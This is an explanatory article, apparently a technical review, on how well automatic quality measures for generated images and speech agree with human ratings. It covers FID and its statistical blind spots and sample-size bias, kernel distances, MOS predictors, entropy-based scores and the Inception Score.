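# Do Automatic Quality Measures for Generated Images and Speech Match Human Judgement?

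## Proxy measures and the human judgements they stand in for

A proxy measure is an automatic score that developers of image and speech generators use in place of human judgements of quality. These generators include programs that make photographs of people who do not exist and programs that read text aloud. People are the final authority on how such output looks and sounds, but asking them takes time and money. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) reduced a reliable test of one image generator to 60 dollars and 30 viewers, who each spent ten minutes on it, but a developer may have hundreds of versions to compare. Listeners also cannot rate every recording a speech generator produces during training. Partly for this reason, *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers to predict listeners' ratings by machine.

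A computer can calculate a proxy measure in seconds, but the measure's usefulness depends on how well it agrees with the human judgements it replaces.

### From pixels and sound waves to features

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel, and a recording as a sequence of numbers tracing air pressure over time. Comparing these numbers directly is a poor substitute for human judgement. Blurring a photograph changes its look a great deal but its pixel values rather little, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. In speech, two people can read a sentence equally well at different speeds, but their waveforms will not line up.

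Most proxy measures therefore first pass the image or recording through an encoder, a neural network already trained for another job. Its first layer multiplies neighbouring input numbers by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, and so combines information from a larger part of the picture or sound. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives good answers for the original job, and the weights then stay fixed. When someone feeds in a new picture, the numbers that a chosen layer produces are the picture's features. Two pictures with similar features are alike in the respects that mattered for the original job, which may not be the respects that matter to a viewer.

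For images, the usual encoder is Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The layer normally used gives 2,048 features per image. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compares Inception-v3 with self-supervised models such as DINOv2, which learn from unlabelled pictures by predicting or matching parts of their own input. Speech researchers also use self-supervised models, such as wav2vec 2.0. A speech encoder typically gives separate features for each short slice of a recording, so a measure built on it also needs a rule for averaging over time or matching slices.

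### Three families of measure, and a fourth kind of score

Pairwise distances compare two individual items, such as an original photograph and a compressed or reconstructed version of it. The developer puts both through the encoder and measures how far apart their features are. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from Zhang and colleagues, is the best-known example. These distances need a reference, and they suit tasks that have a right answer, such as sharpening a blurred video frame.

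A newly generated face has no original to compare it with. Set distances instead measure how much the features of thousands of generated images differ, as a collection, from those of thousands of real images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does this with Inception-v3 features. The score applies to the generator as a whole, not to individual images.

Entropy measures use a model's predicted probabilities. Given part of a recording, some speech models assign a probability to each candidate for the missing or following piece. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one candidate and high when it is spread over many. A related score measures how low a probability the model gave to the sounds that actually came next. Developers treat a high value of either score as a sign of bad speech. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual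 and Speech Generations*, describe the same reasoning for text, where probability-based methods assume that probable output is good output. This assumption may hold for garbled speech but fail for a flat, monotonous reading, which could be very easy to predict.

A MOS predictor is a network trained on recordings paired with listeners' ratings to predict the average rating, or mean opinion score (MOS). SSL-MOS, a baseline in the 2022 challenge, is wav2vec 2.0 with one extra layer, tuned on listening-test data. Because MOS predictors are trained to agree with people, the open question is how far that agreement carries over to new voices, languages and systems. In the three families above, nobody trained the encoder or the probability model to agree with human ratings, so any agreement has to be discovered and explained. LPIPS is a partial exception, since its weights on the features come from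 human comparisons. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) asks researchers to call a MOS predictor's output "predicted MOS", because the score is not an average of listeners' opinions.

### What viewers and listeners judge

"Quality" covers several different judgements, and each kind of experiment gets at only some of them.

Image researchers mostly use forced choice, where the participant must pick one of two answers on every trial. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original. Participants could judge similarity by whatever they chose, such as colour, sharpness or position, so the researchers added a same-or-different test. Participants saw the original for one second, then, after a quarter-second gap, the distorted patch for one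 second, and said whether the two were the same. This test has a correct answer on every trial and measures whether people can see any difference.

Real-or-fake tests measure realism but not diversity. In the untimed version of HYPE, each viewer judges 100 images one at a time, knowing beforehand that half are real and half generated. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers across all the images. At 50%, viewers do no better than guessing; above 50%, the generated images look more real than the photographs. A timed version shows each image for between a tenth of a second and a full second, shortening the exposure after correct answers and lengthening it after mistakes, to find the shortest exposure at which viewers can detect a fake. Stein and colleagues used the untimed design on 41 generators, with more than 1,000 participants and 207,000 responses. A generator that produced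 only one flawless face could fool everybody, but a set distance such as FID would penalise it for the missing variety, so some disagreement between the error rate and FID may be legitimate.

Speech researchers more often run MOS tests. Listeners rate one recording at a time, usually from 1 to 5, and the experimenter averages the ratings. What the average measures depends on what listeners are asked to rate. The guidelines for *NüshuVoice* (2026), a project to give the endangered Chinese script Nüshu a synthetic voice, distinguish naturalness from intelligibility. Naturalness covers fluency and freedom from artefacts, regardless of the words, while intelligibility covers clear and correct pronunciation, even if the sound is unpleasant. Many developers instead estimate intelligibility by running speech recognition on the recording and counting the wrong, missing and extra words to calculate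 the word error rate.

Cooper and colleagues call "naturalness" underspecified because it depends so much on context and on the listener. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) compares four wordings: natural with no definition, human-like, natural as native speech, and natural as non-native speech. An accented recording could easily deserve a high mark for being human-like and a low one for being natural as native speech.

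*CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 25 listeners rated 4,000 recordings for naturalness, similarity to a given speaker and similarity of accent. The genuine human recordings ranked first on both kinds of similarity but ninth on naturalness, behind eight machine systems, probably because the originals contain noise and other flaws that newer synthesisers leave out.

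### Validity

A proxy measure is valid when it agrees with a stated human judgement, over a stated range of systems, for a stated use. Unless all three are specified, the claim that a measure "correlates with human perception" has no definite meaning. This definition follows the spirit of Cooper and colleagues' advice to reviewers that an evaluation should test the author's claim and fit the system's purpose. For example, a synthesiser for language learners should be evaluated with language learners as the listeners.

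The accent test shows why it is necessary to state which human judgement a measure is being compared with. Across the systems, UTMOS, a MOS predictor from 2022, had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with naturalness but only 0.49 with accent similarity. Word error rate had a correlation of −0.40 with naturalness (negative because fewer errors are better), which is weak for a measure that papers often report alongside claims about quality.

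Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For each item, it subtracts the average from the score on each scale and multiplies the two differences. It then adds up the products and rescales the sum to lie between −1 and 1. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same calculation to the ranks of the scores. With no ties it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. It suits readers who want to know which system is best but not by how much. When the automatic measure is a distance, lower is better, so good agreement with human ratings gives a value near −1, and authors often drop the sign.

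### Good overall, useless at the top

Suppose eight speech generators have the following scores, all invented, with higher numbers better in both columns.

| Generator | Listeners' MOS | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 15 |
| B | 2.0 | 28 |
| C | 2.6 | 41 |
| D | 3.2 | 52 |
| E | 4.1 | 72 |
| F | 4.2 | 70 |
| G | 4.3 | 73 |
| H | 4.4 | 71 |

Pearson's correlation over all eight systems is above 0.99, and the rank correlation is 0.88. Among E to H, the four systems a developer would still be considering, both correlations are exactly zero. The proxy separates bad systems from good ones but gives no information about which good one is best. The high overall correlations come from including the poor systems. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

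Correlation can fall in real data when the range of quality narrows. SSL-MOS reached a system-level rank correlation of 0.921 in the 2022 challenge, whose data came from 187 systems. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested the same predictor on only the better systems, because a researcher with a new synthesiser wants to compare it with the best existing ones. The correlation fell to 0.745 on the top quarter and 0.609 on roughly the top eighth. However, the listening tests had also changed, because the better systems were rated again by people who heard only good systems and may have used the scale differently. The fall was also avoidable, since the best entry in the 2024 challenge scored 0.943 and 0.952 on the same two subsets.

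Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, isolate the effect more cleanly. They simulated 1,000 points with a correlation of 0.80, cut them into three bands along one axis and found much lower correlations inside the bands, although the underlying relation was the same throughout. They found a similar pattern when they tested older speech and image measures on real ratings. They propose counting how often a measure puts a pair of items in the right order, leaving out pairs whose ratings are too close to tell apart. They also warn that correlations stabilise only at around 100 items. Comparisons of generators seldom include that many; Stein and colleagues compared 8 to 13 generators for each collection of images.

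### Across systems and across samples

Each generator in the table above had a single score, averaged over many recordings. A measure can match human judgement on these averages and still disagree with it on individual recordings. The next example uses three more invented generators with three recordings each.

| Generator | Ratings of the recordings | Mean rating | Proxy scores of the same recordings | Mean proxy |
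|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 2.0 | 40, 20, 30 | 30 |
| Q | 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | 3.0 | 50, 30, 40 | 40 |
| R | 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 | 4.0 | 60, 40, 50 | 50 |

Pearson's correlation is 1 across the three systems and 0.47 across the nine recordings. Within any one generator it is −0.5, so a developer who used the proxy to discard generator P's worst recordings would remove the wrong ones first. Agreement across systems is needed to choose between finished generators, but agreement across samples is needed to filter one generator's output. Training on the score also requires agreement across samples, because training adjusts individual outputs.

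In the accent test, UTMOS's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.96 across systems to 0.65 across single recordings. Part of such a gap is noise in the ratings and the proxy, which averaging cancels. Averaging doesn't remove an error shared by every recording of one type, so the correlation can also be lower across types than across single recordings. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) compares two predictors of the same design, trained on different data, on deliberately damaged speech. Both had rank correlations of about 0.78 across single recordings. Across types of damage, one reached 0.964 and the other 0.750, largely because the second predicted 3.76 for heavily compressed MP3 speech that listeners had rated 1.43.

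### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Even a perfect measure would not correlate perfectly with a listening test. People disagree, each recording gets only a handful of votes, and the average of those votes misses the true value by some random amount that no measure can predict. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, work out the consequence from one assumption, that the votes on an item would average to its true quality if there were enough of them. The highest Pearson correlation to expect is then

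√( V / (V + v/n) ),

where V is the variance of true quality across the items, v the average variance of the votes on one item, and n the number of votes per item. In 18 real tests of speech, images and video the ceiling lay between 0.86 and 0.99. A measure may beat it now and then by luck, but should not do so consistently on ratings that played no part in its training.

By the same formula, the ceiling falls when the items vary less in true quality. The average vote variance in those tests was 0.64. If true quality has a variance of 0.9, four votes per item give a ceiling of 0.92. If that variance shrinks to 0.1, as happens when only good systems remain, and nothing else changes, the ceiling drops to 0.62. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) reports the same pattern in a set of rated recordings, with a ceiling of 0.954 for all of them and 0.816 for the clean ones alone. The tested predictor's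 correlation with the ratings fell from 0.873 to 0.621. The lower ceiling explains only part of that drop, and the rest is due to the predictor.

A measure may agree poorly with human ratings because the ratings themselves are inconsistent, so it helps to check their consistency before blaming the measure. *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (2025) reports that UTMOS agrees well with the ratings from the 2022 challenge but notably less well with those from another collection, SOMOS, and attributes the difference to poor transfer between datasets. However, when Cumlin split the ratings of each recording at random into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.80 in the challenge data and at only 0.28 in SOMOS. Noisy ratings probably explain part of the difference, but they cannot explain all of it, because the 2025 paper's new intelligibility score matched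 the same SOMOS ratings better than UTMOS did.

Forced choice has a similar limit, but it is higher than a typical person's score. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that people were 73.9% consistent with one another, and they treat that figure as the human ceiling. Strictly, it is the score of a typical person. When four out of five people prefer the left patch, a randomly chosen member of that group agrees with the votes 68% of the time on average, while a measure that always picks the majority's answer scores 80%.

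## Mathematical analysis of distances between sets of samples

Disagreement among viewers limits how well any measure can match their judgement. Set distances such as FID have further limits that follow from their formulas, and deriving these doesn't require a viewer study. A set distance combines an encoder, which extracts features from each sample, with a formula that compares the set of real features with the set of generated ones.

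### The Fréchet distance and FID

Suppose someone has to turn the cloud of generated features into the cloud of real ones by moving its points. The squared Fréchet distance, also known as the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, is the smallest average squared move that does the job, over all ways of pairing the points. For arbitrary clouds in 2,048 dimensions this is hard to calculate. If both clouds are Gaussian (the bell curve in many dimensions), the answer depends only on their means and covariances:

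FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr(C_r) + Tr(C_g) − 2 Tr((C_r C_g)^½)

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID with this formula. m_r and m_g are the mean features of the real and generated images, and the first term is the squared distance between them. C_r and C_g are the covariance matrices of the two sets of features. Their diagonal entries are the variances of individual features, and the other entries measure how each pair of features varies together. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal, so the second and third terms are the total variance of each set. The last term contains the square root of C_r C_g, which is the matrix that gives C_r C_g when multiplied by itself. This term is large when the two sets vary in the same directions, and when the covariances are equal, it cancels the second and third terms exactly.

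Two distributions are identical if they agree on the average of every function in a rich enough family, such as all the powers and products of the features. Heusel and colleagues used only the first two moments, the mean and the covariance, for practical reasons. They assumed the features follow a Gaussian distribution because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the least extra structure.

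To compute FID, a developer takes these steps:

1. Run the real images through Inception-v3 and keep the 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer for each image.
2. Calculate their mean and their 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix.
3. Generate 50,000 images and do the same with them.
4. Put the two means and the two matrices into the formula.

With a single feature the matrices shrink to ordinary variances, and the formula becomes

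(μ_r − μ_g)² + σ_r² + σ_g² − 2σ_r σ_g = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

For a single feature, if the means differ by 0.5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. With many uncorrelated features, FID is the sum of these values over all features. FID also rises when only the correlation between features differs. For example, if two features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but are uncorrelated in the real images and have a correlation of 0.8 in the generated ones, FID is 0.42.

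### The blind spot

A standard normal variable has mean 0 and variance 1. So does a coin flip that gives −1 or +1 with equal probability, since its square is always 1. The formula therefore gives a distance of 0² + (1 − 1)² = 0, even though the normal variable can take any real value and the coin flip only two.

The true squared Fréchet distance between the normal variable and the coin flip is 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.40. This is the smallest average squared change needed to turn the first into the second, achieved by moving every positive value to +1 and every negative value to −1. The Gaussian formula wrongly gives zero because the coin flip is not Gaussian.

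*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that for every distribution with any spread, there is a different distribution such that the FID between the two is zero. If the given distribution is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, an example can be built from independent coin flips along its main axes, scaled to the same spread. The proof generalises earlier examples and covers any measure that uses only means and covariances, whichever encoder supplies the features.

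In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues illustrate the failure in two dimensions. They started with four identical Gaussians on top of one another and moved them apart in stages, adjusting them to keep the overall mean and covariance constant. At all seven stages the Fréchet formula gave a distance of 0 from the starting point, even after the single clump had split into four.

Inception-v3's features are certainly not Gaussian. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) point out in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that the features are never negative and that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. The network also learned to separate a thousand categories, so its features should form clusters. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three standard tests on the features of 30,000 photographs, and all three overwhelmingly rejected normality. FID is still a legitimate comparison of means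 and covariances. After allowing for sampling error, a high score shows that the two sets differ, but a low score does not show that they are alike.

### Sample-size bias

FID can never be negative, so when two sets of images come from the same source, chance differences between them can only raise the score. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and still got an FID of about 8.1 with 10,000 images.

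For a generator's score from N images, Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derive the approximation

average FID_N ≈ FID_∞ + K/N,

where FID_∞ is the score from unlimited images. The reason is that FID is a curved function of estimated averages. Errors in those averages fall above and below the truth and cancel to a first approximation, but their squares do not cancel, and the mean squared error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The constant K depends on how variable the generator's features are and on how sharply the formula curves at that point. Each generator therefore has its own K, and using the same number of images for all of them does not make the comparison fair. Chong and Forsyth trained two copies of one small generator, identical in design, and found that the better copy at one N was the worse at another.

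Bińkowski and colleagues constructed two artificial distributions that were made to resemble Inception features and whose true distances from a third distribution they could calculate. The last column below gives the value at 1/N = 0 of a straight line through the two estimates, plotted against 1/N.

| Distribution | True FID | 50,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Line extended to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
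| First | 1,123.0 | 1,133.7 | 1,128.0 | 1,122.3 |
| Second | 1,114.8 | 1,136.2 | 1,126.4 | 1,116.6 |

The second distribution is better, but with the usual 50,000 samples, FID ranked it worse in all 100 repetitions. With 100,000 samples, FID ranked it better every time. The standard deviations at 50,000 samples were only 0.2 and 0.5, so error bars from repeated sampling would have made the wrong ranking look reliable.

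Extending the line recovers the right order, and Chong and Forsyth turn this into a procedure. They generate 50,000 images, calculate FID on 15 subsets of 5,000 to 50,000 images, fit a line against 1/N and report its value at 1/N = 0. They also space the generator's random inputs evenly, which reduces the noise. To check the method, they use 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000, and the predictions are close.

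A small bias remains, and no method can remove it completely. Bińkowski and colleagues prove this by mixing two distributions in proportions α and 1 − α. The average of any estimator based on n samples is then a polynomial in α, but the true FID is not, because it contains a standard deviation and therefore a square root, so the two cannot agree for every α. Chong and Forsyth accept the proof but argue that the remaining bias is too small to matter, because their lines fit well.

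Bias can also favour a generator with too little variety. Bińkowski and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the real data are standard normal. With samples of ten, their formula gives an average FID of 0.155 for a perfect generator and 0.140 for one whose standard deviation is only 0.9. The true values are 0 and 0.01. Estimates from the narrower distribution are less noisy, and at this sample size that lowers the average FID by more than the missing variety raises it.

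### Kernel distances

A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, averages it over three kinds of pair:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where E denotes an average, x and x′ are two different real images and y and y′ two different generated ones. If generated images resemble real ones as much as each group resembles itself, the terms cancel. The usual estimator leaves out each image's comparison with itself and is then exactly unbiased at any sample size. Individual estimates still vary, and can even come out slightly negative.

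Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is MMD² on Inception-v3 features with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³,

where x·y multiplies the two vectors feature by feature and adds up the products, and d is 2,048. Multiplying out the cube gives products of up to three features, so KID compares means, covariances and third-order averages such as skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution. It assumes no bell curve. However, it still gives zero for the normal variable and the coin flip. Both are symmetric, so their third-order averages are zero too. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 3 for the normal variable and 1 for the coin.

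CMMD, from Jayasumana and colleagues, changes both the kernel and the encoder. Its features come from CLIP, a network that learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions, and its kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), with σ = 10.

The result is multiplied by 1,000 for readability. With this Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical, so in principle it can detect any difference between them. As the four clumps moved apart in the experiment, this distance rose from 0 to 244.9, while the Fréchet formula still gave 0.

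The width σ still matters. For the normal variable and the coin flip, MMD² is 0.044 when σ is 1 but less than 0.00000001 when σ is 10. When the kernel is much wider than the typical distance between points, differences in fine structure add very little to MMD², although its exact value is never zero if the distributions differ. Jayasumana and colleagues report that the width hardly affected the overall trends in their experiments. Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (*APEX*, 2026) regard sensitivity to kernel settings as a serious weakness of MMD, and one of Chen's experiments supports this view. To imitate a generator that repeats itself, Chen replaced a growing share of real features with slightly altered copies of others, then restored the mean and covariance. A Gaussian-kernel score with its width set to the median distance between points had a rank correlation near zero with the share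 replaced. When the width was about a sixth of that distance, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.98.

APEX projects both clouds onto a random line, finds the true Fréchet distance between the two sets of positions along it, and averages the squared result over many lines, without using a kernel. In one dimension the best pairing matches the points in order, so APEX doesn't need to assume a Gaussian distribution, and it would give the correct distance of 0.40 for the coin flip. The developer has to choose the number of lines.

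| Measure | Encoder | Differences it can miss completely | Sample-size bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception-v3 | All beyond means and covariances | Yes, and it varies by generator |
| KID | Inception-v3 | All beyond third-order averages | None |
| CMMD | CLIP | None in the features, but the width may hide some | None |
| APEX | CLIP or DINOv2 | None in the features, given enough lines | Yes, since it cannot be negative |

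### Chen's tests of FID

The coin flip shows that FID can miss a difference, and Chen set out to demonstrate this with actual images. Chen started with 512 small images of random noise and adjusted their pixels step by step, without changing the Inception network, until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of 512 ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. With CIFAR-10, the values were 31.1 and 76.0. KID was also practically zero for both the noise and the real photographs, although Chen had not optimised the images to lower it.

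Noise images beat real photographs on FID by such a wide margin largely because of sample-size bias. With only 512 images, far too few for 2,048 features, real photographs score badly even against other real photographs. The noise images had an advantage because they were fitted to the reference sample itself, including its chance variations. With unlimited images, real photographs would score zero, which noise could at best match. Another of Chen's tests comes closer to that situation. Chen drew artificial two-clump features from a distribution with the right mean and covariance, without fitting them to a particular sample. At 25,000 samples, their FID was 2.00, against 1.99 for real features, so FID did not distinguish the two, but it did not favour the artificial ones either.

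Chen proposes a replacement called ZID, which combines six statistics based on kernels and on rankings of similarity. The method repeatedly shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" to measure how large a score arises by chance. The noise images scored 17.2, against 0.86 for real photographs, and none of 499 shuffles reached 17.2.

To find out which kinds of difference each measure can rank by severity, Chen altered real CIFAR-10 features in eight ways, mildly and severely, and counted how often each measure gave the severe version a score at least as bad as the mild one's. Chen tested 100 pairs for each alteration, with 200 images per set and the features reduced to 128 dimensions.

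| Alteration | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Added linear correlation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Points outside the normal range of the data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reduced variety | 27% | 64% | 100% |
| Added non-linear dependence | 45% | 61% | 92% |
| Skewness | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| Heavier or lighter tails | 52% | 48% | 100% |
| Two clumps instead of one | 55% | 59% | 83% |

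In the last four rows, Chen restored the original mean and covariance after each alteration, so FID could do no better than chance. Its failure on reduced variety is more worrying, because the covariance does shrink and FID should detect this, yet it ranked the pair wrongly 73 times out of 100. The most likely cause is the bias towards narrow distributions in Bińkowski and colleagues' example, which is severe with 200 images and 128 features. ZID ranked at least 83% of the pairs correctly for every alteration, but Chen designed both the measure and the tests.

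FID did much better on the output of real generators. Chen restricted the random inputs of StyleGAN2-ADA, which generates faces, and compared the results with its unrestricted output. This technique, called truncation, reduces variety but produces fewer failures. With 5,000 images per setting, FID correctly rose as the truncation tightened, from 5.97 to 6.97, 22.13 and 57.89. For DiT-XL/2, another image generator, Chen varied the guidance strength, which controls how closely the output follows the requested category. FID, KID and ZID were all lowest, meaning closest to real photographs, at the same one of four settings. For BigGAN, KID and ZID rose with every tightening of the truncation, but FID was lowest at an intermediate setting.

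A distance also does not show the direction of a generator's error. DiT-XL/2's images were too scattered at the lowest guidance and too alike at the highest, and FID was higher at both ends than in between. ZID gives the direction separately, as a positive or negative sign.

### What the features discard

Changing the distance formula does not correct flaws in the encoder. Every set distance is computed only from the features, so swapping one picture for another with the same features leaves the score unchanged. If an encoder recorded only average brightness, FID, KID, CMMD and APEX would all give a distance of zero between a set of family photographs and a set of plain grey squares with matching brightnesses. Inception-v3 keeps far more information, but it reduces 268,203 input numbers (a 299 × 299 picture in three colours) to 2,048. A deformed hand may matter little to the sorting task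 that Inception-v3 learned, and so may have little effect on those 2,048 numbers. An encoder's features can also change greatly because of something viewers hardly notice, such as how the software resized the picture.

Comparing different formulas on the same encoder helps show whether a fault lies in the formula or the encoder. FID failed to detect Chen's noise images, but ZID detected them from the same Inception features, so the features contained the information and FID's formula discarded it. Jayasumana and colleagues' viewing test points to the encoder instead, since KID was wrong in the same way as FID and only CMMD agreed with the raters. However, CMMD also uses a different kernel, so that comparison does not isolate the encoder. Gallegati and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by applying both MMD and their own distance to DINOv2 features.

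### From the formula to the viewer

Chen's proof shows that a set with the wrong distribution and a perfect FID always exists, but not that any generator produces one. Making the noise images required an optimiser that directly targeted the mean and covariance. Ordinary generators that produce bad pictures may nearly always change the mean or covariance too. If so, this weakness would rarely matter, at least until someone trains a generator to lower its FID. Sample-size bias is a more common problem because it affects every comparison of two generators with similar scores. Even in those comparisons, the mathematics can only establish which generator's features are closer to the real ones.

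Real-or-fake tests do not detect a lack of variety, so viewers' judgements of truncated images may well differ from FID scores. In the StyleGAN2-ADA test, FID got steadily worse as the truncation tightened, but the share of generated faces whose features lay close to those of the reference faces rose from 82% to 96%. Chen did not show the images to viewers, so the experiment cannot determine which set people would have preferred.

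## Mathematical analysis of entropy measures

A set distance such as FID compares generated output with real samples. An entropy measure needs only the output and a trained model that assigns probabilities. Entropy is the spread of those probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose a speech model gives four possible sounds the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first contributes −0.7 ln 0.7 = 0.25 and each of the others 0.23, so the entropy is 0.94 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Four equal probabilities would give ln 4 = 1.39 nats, the maximum for four outcomes, and complete certainty would give zero. Many papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits instead; one nat is 1.44 bits.

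### Three quantities called entropy

Researchers use the word for three different quantities. Prediction entropy is the spread of a model's probabilities at one moment, averaged over the recording. Ravuri, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Predictor*, calculate it as

(1/w) Σ H(Lₜ),

where w is the number of short time windows and Lₜ is the model's predicted distribution for window t.

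Cross-entropy measures how improbable the model finds the sequence that actually occurred. For a sequence of n tokens (the discrete units into which software divides text or speech), it is

−(1/n) Σ ln R(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where R is the probability the model gave to token xₜ after seeing the earlier ones. Perplexity is e raised to this power. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicted no better than if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

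To compute token-frequency entropy, the researcher counts how often each token occurs and puts each token's share of the total into the formula for H. This calculation ignores token order and involves no prediction.

The table shows all three for long sequences of the tokens A, B, C and D. The model gives A a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, whatever came before.

| Sequence | Prediction entropy | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | Token-frequency entropy |
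|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% A and 10% each of B, C and D, in random order | 0.94 | 0.94 | 2.56 | 0.94 |
| A repeated | 0.94 | 0.36 | 1.43 | 0 |
| B repeated | 0.94 | 2.30 | 10.00 | 0 |
| ABCD repeated | 0.94 | 1.82 | 6.15 | 1.39 |

The three entropies are equal only when the tokens occur as often as the model predicts. A better model would predict the cycle in the last row, so its prediction entropy and cross-entropy would fall towards zero, but the token-frequency entropy would stay at its maximum.

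### Token statistics of noisy speech

These quantities also diverge on real speech. In *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) studied 13 neural audio codecs, networks that compress sound into tokens, usually from a learned list called a codebook. They encoded three collections of about ten hours of speech each, both clean and with added noise as loud as the speech. The noise was either white noise (a steady hiss) or recordings from places such as cafeterias, buses and metro trains. They also calculated next-token entropy, the prediction entropy of a simple model that counts which token follows which.

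| Codec design | White noise: token-frequency entropy | White noise: next-token entropy (mean) | Real-world noise: token-frequency entropy | Real-world noise: next-token entropy (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several codebooks (7 codecs) | −4.40 to −0.99 | −1.31 | −1.54 to +0.45 | +0.63 |
| One large codebook (3 codecs) | −3.48 to −3.33 | +0.74 | −1.04 to −0.61 | +0.56 |
| Other designs (3 codecs) | −1.09 to −0.08 | +0.34 | −0.19 to +0.15 | +0.27 |

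White noise lowered token-frequency entropy by about 1 to 4.4 bits compared with clean speech in 11 of the 13 codecs. In the AudioDec codec, entropy fell from the equivalent of 172 equally common tokens to about eight. Treating high entropy as a sign of damage would therefore rank the hissing recordings above the clean ones. Treating low entropy as a sign of damage does not work either, because real-world noise of the same loudness changed entropy comparatively little.

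In the codecs with one large codebook, white noise lowered token-frequency entropy but raised next-token entropy. This is possible because next-token entropy equals token-frequency entropy minus the information that each token gives about the next, and noise can destroy that information. Part of the rise may be due to limited data, though. One of these codebooks has 65,536 entries, so even ten hours of speech contain few examples of what follows each token, which makes clean speech look more predictable than it is. When noise concentrates the speech on fewer tokens, each has more examples and this bias shrinks.

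Park and colleagues had more success when they measured how far the token frequencies shifted from those of clean speech. Under real-world noise, this shift correlated with UTMOS at −0.76 across 12 codecs, but under white noise at only 0.15. UTMOS is itself only a prediction of listener ratings, so neither figure shows agreement with listeners.

### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, combined two entropies in one measure of image quality. They reasoned that a good picture contains a recognisable object, so a classifier should put most of its probability on one class. A good generator should also produce many kinds of object, so the class probabilities averaged over all its pictures should be spread out. Their Inception Score is

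IS = exp( E KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ),

where p(y|x) is the probability that the Inception network gives to class y for image x, p(y) is the average of these probabilities over all generated images, and E is an average over images. KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p departs from q and is zero only when they are identical. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference turns the exponent into

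E Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) − E Σ p(y|x) ln p(y).

The left-hand term is minus the average entropy of the individual images. In the right-hand term, ln p(y) is the same for every image, so averaging turns p(y|x) into p(y), and the term becomes the entropy of the overall class proportions. Therefore

IS = exp( overall class entropy − average per-image class entropy ).

Suppose the classifier has four classes and gives every image a probability of 0.7 for one class and 0.1 for each of the others, and each class gets the highest probability equally often. The overall proportions are then equal and the score is exp(1.39 − 0.94) = 1.56. If the classifier were certain about every image, the score would be 4.

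The real network has 1,000 classes, so the maximum score is 1,000. A generator can reach it by repeating the same thousand pictures, one per class, in equal numbers, provided the classifier assigns each one to its class with certainty. A generator that made varied, flawless photographs of a single class would score 1, the same as one that always produced the same blank picture.

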